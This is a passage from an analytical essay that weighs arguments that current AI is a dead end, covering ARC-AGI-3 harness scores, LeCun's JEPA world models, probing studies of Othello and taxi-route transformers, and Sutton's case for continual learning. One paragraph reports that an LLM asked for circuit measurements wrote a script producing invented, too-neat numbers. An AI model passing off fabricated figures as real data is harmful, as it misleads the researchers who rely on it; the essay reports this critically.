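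The standard harness gives the model the current picture and any notes it saved. It drops the rest of the model's earlier reasoning, so the model may have to work out again why it made its last move. The provider adapter keeps that reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts when the record gets too long.

Letting Astra remember also saved money. Its 62.7% score on the standard harness cost $26,098, while its 99.9% score with the adapter cost $18,817. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens when both harnesses led to a solution. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. More reasoning also saved money on the standard harness, where a medium-effort run scored 38.6% and cost $48,090 because Astra took more actions to finish the games.

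TNW rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since Sol got that score on the standard harness. Still, the score on that harness alone rose eightfold in under two months. Memory had also helped Sol, the older model. OpenAI tripled Sol's scores in July by turning on the same two features, and Sol then completed all six levels of the game in which nobody had passed the first.

The pattern has continued with newer models, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

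| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

A harness can make a score misleading if its designers put their own solutions into it. Before launch, the ARC Prize Foundation saw Opus 4.6 score 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but 0% on another game with or without the harness. The foundation also built a harness that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. The provider adapter, by contrast, contains nothing about the games. It gives the model back its own earlier reasoning, much as a person playing for the first time remembers the last few minutes.

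*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does more than give the model a memory. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from an official 13.3% to 95.4%, with no change to its weights. The figure is generous, because the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and Zeng and colleagues reran games with low scores and kept the better result. Still, it suggests that the older model already had much of the ability and lacked a good method. Two months later, Astra was writing down rules without such a harness.

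### How the contest entries worked

ARC Prize also runs contests with much tighter limits. Entries have no internet access, so they cannot use models like GPT or Claude, and winners must publish their code. Faisal reports that in the results on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and three other teams also scored above 85%. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. It had also won a small trial contest in 2025 with 12.58%, using a network that learned which actions would change the picture.

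*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems. It runs a freely available language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit on modest hardware, inside the harness of OpenAI's Codex. For the grid puzzles, several agents separately write programs that might perform the transformation and test them on the examples. Another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the games, each agent tries a short series of actions to test a guess about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can consult after its context window fills up. The system scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contests' public leaderboards.

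Alexis Fox and colleagues, who built the Duke harness, won the best paper prize for a related idea. Their system keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search that record with code.

These systems are hybrids in a loose sense, since a neural network writes explicit rules and ordinary software runs them. Marcus could claim some credit for that. But the network still generates the guesses, so the entrants did repurpose current AI. Very different systems scored much lower. A network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger got 13.3% on that test's public tasks by searching for programs without any neural network, as described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

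### General ability or targeted training

High scores would mean less if developers had trained their models for these tests, and for the first two versions they probably did. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and the colour each number stands for is a convention of the test. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, so it must have picked up the convention in training. The *ARC-AGI-3* report also explains how a developer could go beyond the published puzzles by having a model invent and solve similar ones, keeping the solutions that pass a check, training on the reasoning and repeating the process. After millions of puzzles, most hidden ones would resemble something in the training data.

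For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. That prevents models from memorising solutions, but developers can still train them on thousands of other invented games. Chollet warned in February that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted the test. Outsiders do not know how much training of this kind Astra had.

Even if Astra had practised a great deal, it would still have had to discover the rules and goal of each hidden game in about as few moves as a person. Lake and Baroni's network had also practised at length, and every language in its test was new to it. In both cases, practice could have taught the system how to learn within a certain family of problems. This is more than Marcus's copying network could do but less than general intelligence, and its importance depends on the size of the family.

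Grid puzzles may be a special kind of problem. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that every ARC puzzle has a single correct solution, which the solver reaches by finding the simplest rule that fits. An airline settling a passenger's complaint may have several defensible options and no simple rule for choosing between them. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are more open, but each still has a definite way to win.

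The test's makers never took a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI," Lukas Donkers, one of its game developers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, before any model had beaten the test. He added that until one did, people could be confident that AGI had not arrived. Chollet, in a remark that Willison also quotes, called the first version "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible" and said that passing it showed only that a system had some fluid intelligence.

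But Chollet has changed his mind about the pace, as his earlier forecast for AGI shows. He still has doubts about where the ability applies. The *ARC-AGI-3* report, which he co-wrote in the spring, says that reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers it well and their answers can be checked exactly. It describes this dependence as strange, because human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field. That overstates human ability, since a strong chess player reasons badly about chemistry until she has learned some. The need for an exact check is a more serious restriction, and a game that ends when the player wins provides such a check.

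### Claims of a limit on novelty

These results expose a weakness in Marcus's claim. A critic could have said before September that unexplained games lay outside the training distribution, then said afterwards that they must have been inside it. Such a claim is testable only if someone specifies what the distribution includes before seeing the results.

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue that LLMs fail at any task that meets one of three conditions: it lies outside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of the training examples), it needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or it depends on information from after training ended.

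Binary numbers are a counterexample to the first condition. Suppose 0111 is missing from the training data. A weighted average of other numbers can equal 0111, digit by digit, only if each of them has 0 in first place and 1 in the other three, and no other number does. The same is true of every missing number, so they all lie outside the convex hull of the training data. Yet a network trained to copy a random half of all ten-digit binary numbers can easily copy the other half. The numbers that Marcus's network failed on were also outside the hull, so the hull can't explain the difference. His network failed because one digit never varied in its training data.

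Kimuya and colleagues asked an LLM to produce measurements from an electrical circuit with diodes, and compared them with real ones. The model wrote a script to generate the numbers, which were far too neat. Resistance, voltage and current agreed to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, whereas the real measurements were off by about 0.006 ohms. Giving the model a full description of the procedure did not fix the problem.

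This is a good reason not to accept a model's invented numbers as data, but it is weak evidence of a limit built into LLMs. A physicist who made up measurements at her desk would not be doing science either. She would have to connect the instruments and take readings, and a model can do the same if a harness gives it access to them. A model with a search tool can also find information from after its training ended.

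In 2026, AI systems also proved long-open conjectures. No training data contained these proofs, so they are hard to reconcile with a strict limit on novelty. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team describes such work as exhaustive effort on problems that people had already formalised, which leaves open whether AI can come up with fundamentally new ideas. The team is building ARC-AGI-4 to test this and aims to release it in the first quarter of 2027.

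## Whether predicting text can give a system a model of the world

GPT-6 Astra used a small world model when it wrote down the rules of an unfamiliar game and planned its moves with them, because the rules let it predict what each move would do. Yann LeCun doubts that language models can build a world model of the physical world. In his version of the dead-end argument, a world model is the property P. He has left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is building a different kind of system intended to have one.

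### LeCun's argument

LeCun set out his case at a conference in Paris in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Together with his earlier writing, it comes to four steps:

1. To plan, a system has to predict what each possible action would lead to.
2. Text carries too little of the physical world for a system to learn this from it.
3. Video carries far more, but predicting every pixel fails, because most of the detail in a scene is unpredictable.
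4. A system should therefore turn each scene into an abstract representation and make its predictions there.

If someone drops a bottle, for example, anyone can predict that it will fall and perhaps splash, but nobody can predict each droplet.

The first step has some mathematical support. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) cites a formal argument by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, at least implicitly. But this helps LeCun less than it seems to, because if the argument is right, a language-model agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals already has a world model, whatever its makers trained it to predict.

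The third step rests partly on the number of possible outputs. A language model can give a probability to each of its 250,000 or so tokens, but even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, in 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, too many to give each a probability. Developers could instead have a network output a single predicted picture and penalise the squared error of each pixel, but then it learns to predict blurred pictures. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right and will fill one of two pixels, where a filled pixel counts as 1 and an empty one as 0. A network that predicts one side has an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1. A network that makes both pixels half-grey always has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so training favours the blur.

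Current video generators avoid this by producing one plausible outcome with invented details. But French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that the idea of a generative model "does not work in the real world". That is too strong as a general claim about predicting pixels. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, lists generative models that imitate games such as Minecraft well enough for agents to learn inside them. It is easier to defend the milder objection that predicting every pixel wastes capacity on details that don't affect any decision.

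### A four-year-old's data

LeCun supports the second step with a calculation, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports for the Chinese news site DoNews. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that makes

20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 0.6 to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

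16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

But the two totals are nearly equal, so they do not show that language models have too little data. The models may still have the wrong kind of data, but counting bytes cannot establish that. A camera pointed at a blank wall could record 115 terabytes in 16,000 hours, and a system would learn almost nothing from the footage. Text, by contrast, comes from people who have already observed the world and summarized it, as in "Glasses break when you drop them," which takes about 30 bytes. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but thinks it still contains a lot of evidence about how things move and behave.

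People who are blind from birth receive none of those 115 terabytes and still grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so human intelligence doesn't depend on that much visual data. This doesn't show that text would be enough, because blind children also hear, touch and move things, and so learn directly what their actions do.

The calculation also leaves out the images and video that many current models train on. LeCun answers that developers cut the images into tokens and mix them with text, which he thinks still misses most of what matters about the physical world. He is objecting to the training method rather than the data, so his objection depends on whether his own method does better.

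### How a JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. LeWorldModel, the system that Maes and colleagues describe, is a small and complete example. It learns from recordings of a simulated robot or other moving object, together with the actions that someone or something took. Training repeats three operations:

1. A network called the encoder turns a video frame of about 150,000 numbers into a vector z of 192 numbers.
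2. A second network, the predictor, takes the current vector and the action a, and outputs a guess at the vector for the next frame.
3. The encoder processes the frame that did come next, and the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the result.

loss = ‖pred(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

This loss does not require the system to reproduce the picture, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the droplets.

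The encoder supplies both the predictor's input and its target. If it gives every frame the same 192 numbers, every prediction is perfect but the system has learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) likens earlier attempts at preventing collapse to Whac-A-Mole. Some designs took their targets from a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder, and others froze an encoder already trained on millions of photographs. One design that trained all its parts together needed a loss with seven terms.

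LeJEPA replaces these remedies with a single penalty, SIGReg, which pushes the vectors for many frames to spread out like a bell curve in every direction. The program picks a random direction, measures how far along it each frame's vector lies, and scores how much these numbers differ from a standard bell curve. It repeats this for many directions (1,024 in LeWorldModel) and averages the scores. A theorem of Cramér and Wold implies that the whole cloud of vectors has the desired shape if the numbers form a standard bell curve along every direction. A collapsed encoder gives every frame the same vector, so the numbers along any direction are all identical and the penalty is large. The full loss is the prediction error plus λ times the penalty, and λ is the only setting that needs much tuning.

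*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, LeJEPA finds the true variables behind what it observes. The paper assumes that these variables are independent and follow bell curves, and that each has a correlation of ρ with its own value a moment later. If the encoder's output is a linear function of the variables, its correlation over time is also ρ. Any quadratic part has a correlation of only ρ², and any cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, for example, these are 0.81 and 0.73. Since a low loss requires a high correlation, the best encoder is linear and reproduces the true variables up to a rotation.

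Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they study, this guarantee holds only for variables that follow a bell curve. Everyday variables often break the proof's assumptions. For example, whether a door is open or shut doesn't follow a bell curve, and a ball's next position depends on its speed as well as its current position. The proof gives a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the method works in an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

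### What JEPAs have done so far

LeJEPA learns from photographs without labels. A large version, with a simple classifier added on top, sorted the ImageNet photographs into their 1,000 classes with 79% accuracy. This shows that the vectors it produces hold useful information, but sorting photographs involves no planning.

LeWorldModel plans by encoding the present frame and a picture of the goal, then trying random sequences of actions in the predictor. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal and generates new ones similar to them. It carries out the first few actions, then plans again. The model has 15 million weights and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It makes a full plan in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, another model that uses a frozen image encoder.

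Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. It beat both rival JEPAs at pushing a block into position and at reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm. Both rivals did better on the simplest task, moving between two rooms, perhaps because such a simple world has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional bell curve. LeWorldModel's prediction error jumped clearly when an object teleported, but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour.

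Planning works only over short horizons, partly because prediction errors accumulate when the predictor uses its own output as input. LeCun's compounding-error formula describes the same problem in language models. Frequent replanning limits this accumulation, much as checking and retrying do for an agent.

### The model 660 times smaller

The best-known result for LeCun's side comes from *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), which appeared on 29 October and compared a text JEPA of 109 million weights with language models of up to 72 billion. A French news report, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), describes the paper as claiming that a small, well-fed model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger.

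The comparison was narrower than that. It used 1,024 pictures, each with an accompanying text. For each pair, it took the ten other pictures that DINOv2, an image network, represents most similarly and the ten other texts that the text model represents most similarly, then counted how many of the ten matched. On average, 1.84 matched for the small JEPA and 1.54 for the largest language model, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

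The JEPA had learned to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same picture. It trained on three descriptions of each of 940 million web images, two of them written by an image-captioning model, so its training text was full of visual detail. The big language models had trained on text of every kind. A fairer test in the same paper gave both methods the same texts. The JEPA needed 21.6 million samples to reach the score that next-token prediction reached with 900 million, about 42 times as many.

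This is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to make text representations match those of images. It is very little evidence about planning or reasoning, which the test did not involve, and the paper's theory explicitly excludes JEPAs that serve as world models. The result is also in tension with LeCun's second step, because the small JEPA received only text.

A follow-up in November showed the dependence on language models more clearly. In *Platonic Reasoning*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text JEPA on Wikipedia and asked a language model to write the alternative descriptions by imagining the scene behind each text. To answer questions about physical simulations, they trained another text JEPA on writing about that subject, linked it to a network that had learned from the simulations, and had a language model write the answers. With ten labelled examples,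 plus a few hundred more for choosing the settings, this system scored 66.2, while leading open vision-language models trained on the same ten scored at most 51.3. On photographs and sounds, models that can already process them directly still did better. This design repurposes language models, because the language model does the reasoning while the other networks supply knowledge of the physical system.

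### Board states inside an Othello model

None of this settles whether next-token prediction by itself produces a world model. To test this, researchers have trained transformers on small worlds whose true state they know.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and flip each other's. The data did not include the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity, and it was correct about 98% of the time. When they edited that activity to represent a different position, the transformer predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had therefore built a representation of the board and was using it to predict moves.

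But a transformer can predict legal moves without knowing much about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

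Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests. A model with a true picture of the world should accept the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states. By these tests, Othello models that played legal moves very well could still be far from having recovered the game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a later paper by Vafa and others, found that the models tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, which may explain the failure.

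### The taxi driver's map

In one example, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each ride was given only as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The models chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models also performed much worse when detours forced them off their chosen route.

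This looked like strong support for LeCun, since the models predicted well but seemed to have an inaccurate map of the city. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examined the evidence by looking inside the networks. One model, trained on random routes through the city, had a very accurate internal map. The researchers could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity almost without error. When they edited that activity to place the taxi at another intersection, the model usually chose a correct turn from the new location.

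That model went wrong because it lost track of its location on the map. The network has only 1,600 numbers at each position to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so their representations overlap. When a ride has already been long but is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can take over. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

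The models that had trained on shortest routes did have poor maps.

| Training routes | Intersections the researchers could reliably read from the network | Rides with no illegal move | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The first model was smaller than the others, but the second and third were the same size, so most of the difference comes from the data. Someone who only takes the quickest way to work may learn the route without learning the city. Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that a model can predict accurately and still have a bad map, but next-token prediction does not have to produce one.

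Beckmann and colleagues also tested a transformer trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, an objective much like a JEPA's. The researchers could then read out the correct next intersection for 94.8% of moves, compared with 81.9% for a transformer of the same size without the extra objective. LeCun can cite this as support for predicting in an abstract space, but it also counts against the premise No addition, because the researchers got the benefit by adding a term to a transformer's loss.

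### Kepler and Newton

The second well-known failure comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which Vafa and three colleagues trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits. They then tested what it had learned by giving it a little data on a new task and observing how it extrapolated. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics, its force predictions should have tended to follow his law of gravitation. They did not, even though the model had trained on 20 billion tokens and predicted the planets' positions very accurately.

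Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices and made three changes:

- **Continuous coordinates.** The original model had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two, and the model never fully learned which were close together. It could hardly work out a force that depends on distance. The new version took the coordinates as plain numbers.
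- **Noise in the training data.** With plain numbers, small errors in one prediction threw off the next. Training on slightly wrong positions taught the network to recover.
- **A short memory.** With a long stretch of the orbit available, the transformer fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler did. When it could attend only to the last few positions, it came to represent the gravitational force instead.

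The third change works because, over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so everything except the acceleration is already in the last two positions, and the network has to work out the acceleration.

The repaired system is still a transformer that learns by gradient descent. But the researchers already knew the law when they chose the short window, and a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know whether to shorten the window or lengthen it. Planets do move in ellipses, so the ellipse was correct, and it fails only when someone asks about forces or adds a second planet.

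Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks LLMs cannot make moves like the one from Kepler to Newton. According to 杨's summary of his paper, LLMs lack the creative leaps of human genius, and an AI system would need to run embodied simulations in a virtual environment to gain physical intuition before it derives formulas or writes code. The new proofs of old conjectures do not refute him, because people had already posed the questions. But creative leaps may not all need physical intuition, since much of number theory owes little to it. His remedy also does not rule out current AI, since a harness can already give a language model a physics simulator, although using one to test an idea may not provide the kind of intuition he has in mind.

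### When world models are wrong too

Systems designed as world models can have the same hidden fault as the taxi models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested LeWorldModel and two older systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on three of the simplest control problems: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a jointed arm. They call a model faithful if it keeps all the information about the true state and if predicting a step gives the same result as taking the step and encoding the outcome. None of the three systems solved its tasks by modelling them faithfully.

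DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. Both also have parts that learn directly which actions bring reward, and these can make up for a poor world model. When TD-MPC2 had to plan without those parts, using only its predictions, the versions that learned from images did much worse on the pendulum and cart tasks. LeWorldModel has no such parts, and its predictions were not good enough for these tasks. The models often had trouble with speed, which a single image does not show.

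These are small systems, and a larger JEPA might do better. But the results remove one reason to think a new architecture would avoid the problem. Training any system to predict tokens or abstract vectors rewards it for accurate predictions on the data it gets, and it can often make those with a wrong model of the world.

### Robots

In Paris, LeCun used a simpler test of whether AI understands the physical world, which was to look at what it can do. He said that there are no domestic robots, that no machine can do what a cat can, and that LLMs are "completely useless" for signals from video and industrial sensors.

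The last claim already looks outdated. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks that involved controlling a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, so it can do such tasks but is far from dependable. If episodes succeed or fail independently, it would complete three in a row only 23% of the time. The simulation also leaves out worn joints, slippery floors and much else that makes real robots difficult to control.

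Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in the same month. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. At that rate, someone would have to deal with 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts. DeepMind made the first Gemini Robotics model by training Google's Gemini language model further to output movements.

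LeCun could fairly reply that packing parts on a production line is much easier than working in a stranger's kitchen, and that robot models like these learn from images and recorded movements as well as text. His claim that text alone is not enough may well be right. But developers are not limited to text, and so far they have trained the same kind of network on other data too.

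## Whether a system must keep learning after it is trained

Developers nearly always stop training a network before they release it, whether it was trained on text, images or a robot's movements. Its weights then stay the same until the next version. Richard Sutton thinks no such system can be truly intelligent. In his argument, the property P is continual learning, which means lasting change in what a system knows or can do, from experience after its initial training.

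### Sutton's argument

In his September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton adopts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his view, an intelligent system tries things, observes the results and adjusts. Its knowledge consists of predictions about its own experience, which it can test against what happens next. A language model learns from records of what people did. If it gives bad advice, nothing in the conversation corrects its weights.

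Patel objected that next-token prediction also involves predicting and then correcting. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. A model can guess how a user will reply, he said, but an unexpected reply does not change it. Such a reply does leave the weights unchanged, but it enters the context and affects everything the model writes afterwards. Sutton's answer therefore depends largely on whether a change in the context counts as learning.

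Sutton thinks a system must keep learning because of the "big world hypothesis". The world contains other agents as complex as the system itself, so no system can model all of it. The system has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what particular clients like, which nobody could have put into a system's training data.

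Khurram Javed argues in the Sequoia Capital interview that artificial data do not solve this, because a person has to decide which data are good. To generate the right data for a drone that steers by echolocation, someone would first have to work out how such a drone should fly.

The hypothesis is a good argument that systems need new information after training, but it does not show that the information has to change their weights. A system could look the information up, which is partly how a new refund clerk learns an airline's rules.

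### "The Bitter Lesson"

People who favour scaling up language models often cite Sutton's own essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in support. It reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first and then held them back. The breakthroughs came from search and learning, which keep improving with more computation.

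Sutton says language models use enormous computation but depend on human knowledge, and the internet holds only a finite amount of it. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. When Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add experience, Sutton conceded that this was not a bad idea in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that people become attached to the human-knowledge approach.

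AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, gives him some support, because it played better after learning without human games. But a Go program can play itself millions of times with a clear result each time, whereas a company cannot practise on its customers like that. AlphaZero was also far from a fresh start, because it replaced AlphaGo's data and weights but kept its combination of a neural network and tree search. Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

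### The OaK design

Sutton's proposed alternative is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving that continues until some condition is met, such as walking until you reach the door. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), an OaK agent would set its own problems, much as a baby does with toys:

1. It forms a feature, a new way to describe its situation, such as "the rattle is making a noise".
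2. It makes the feature into a subproblem: how to get the noise again.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem.
4. It learns what the option leads to, and adds this to a world model that it can use for planning.

Rewards may come long after the actions that earned them, so the agent also learns a value function, which predicts how well things will turn out. At each step it computes

prediction error = reward + new prediction − old prediction

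Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 40% chance of winning, then captures a piece and raises the estimate to 55%. The reward is still zero, but the error is +0.15, so the program learns to favor that move long before the game ends. This method, temporal difference learning, is one of Sutton's best-known contributions.

In the same lecture, at MIT in May 2026, Sutton said that OaK needs reliable continual learning and that "we don't have it yet". He gave this as the main reason he could not show large-scale examples. His proposed replacement for language models therefore still lacks a property that he finds missing from them. He and Javed founded Oak Lab in July to pursue the idea. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes their goal of a trillion-weight agent that learns in real time on 20 watts, which Javed describes as impossible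 with current technology. Fortune (2026) reported that other new companies, including Adaption Labs and Core Automation, are also working on continual learning.

### Why networks forget

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which has been known since 1989. When a network learns something new, it often loses what it had learned before.

Even a node with two weights can lose an old task when it learns a new one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 1. Task B is to output 0 when only the first input is 1. Training on B lowers w₁ to 0 but doesn't change w₂, because its input is zero. The node now gets B right, but its output on A has fallen from 2 to 1.

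Weights of 0 and 2 would have solved both tasks, and gradient descent finds them if training alternates between A and B. That is why developers usually mix old data with new, or retrain from scratch on all of it. A system that learns from a single stream of experience would have to store old examples or find another method.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give each weight its own learning rate and have the system learn these rates too. If w₁ had learned at a ninth of the speed of w₂, training on A would have produced weights of 0.2 and 1.8, and the output on A would still be 1.8 after training on B. The example also shows why Javed wants to train a new network from the beginning. If w₁ had been slowed down only after training on A had set both weights to 1, training on B would have done the same damage more slowly.

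### Why networks stop learning

Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote, using a long series of tasks made from ImageNet photographs. Each task used 1,200 pictures to train a network to tell two kinds of object apart, and 200 others to test it. The network classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as badly as a network with a single layer of weights, or worse, although the tasks were no harder.

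In a second test, the network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. A third test used a simulated four-legged robot and a standard reinforcement learning method that developers have also used to tune language models. The robot's walking improved for about 3 million training steps and then became much worse. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

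One cause is that nodes go dormant. If a node turns negative sums into zero, and its sum is negative for every input, its output is always zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the node's incoming weights is then also zero, so gradient descent cannot adjust them to make the node active again.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary gradient descent with occasional replacement of the least useful nodes. The program keeps a running score for each node:

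new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

It gives the lowest-scoring node new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not change the network's output at first. Because a new node would otherwise have the lowest score, it is protected from replacement for a set number of updates. In the 100-object test, the program replaced about one node in the last 512-node layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. A simple penalty on large weights was enough in the first test but not in this one.

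The study did not include language models, because training them repeatedly would have cost too much. In another test, larger networks lost less plasticity but still lost some. The study also did not test whether the remedy helps with forgetting, since the networks in the 100-object test kept practising on the old objects.

The paper nevertheless weakens the strongest form of Sutton's argument. It states that plasticity loss is "not intrinsic to deep learning", and its remedy keeps the network and gradient descent. This fits poorly with Sutton's announcement of Oak Lab, which says that deep learning needs "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas".

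### What language models do instead

Most current systems keep their weights fixed in use and put new information elsewhere.

| Method | What persists | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in context | Earlier text and results | Until the text leaves the context window |
| Notes and memory files | Written facts, lessons and scripts | Until someone or something deletes them |
| Reinforcement learning before release | Changed weights | The life of the model |
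| Periodic retraining | Changed weights, often in a new network | Until the next version |

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much the first two methods help. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It scores higher if it needs fewer queries, so it benefits from remembering what it has found out. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong. The researchers also ran the same system without any memory of earlier questions and calculated

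gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If experience raises a score from 40% to 55%, for example, the gain is 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The largest gain across six fields was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, a dedicated memory system, gained only 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often stuck to wrong early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

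So these systems did learn from experience, but missed most of the possible improvement. The tests used models from the first half of 2026, and memory can matter much more elsewhere, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on office work. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The agents' weights were fixed, but they kept notes and skills from task to task. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, even though it got feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

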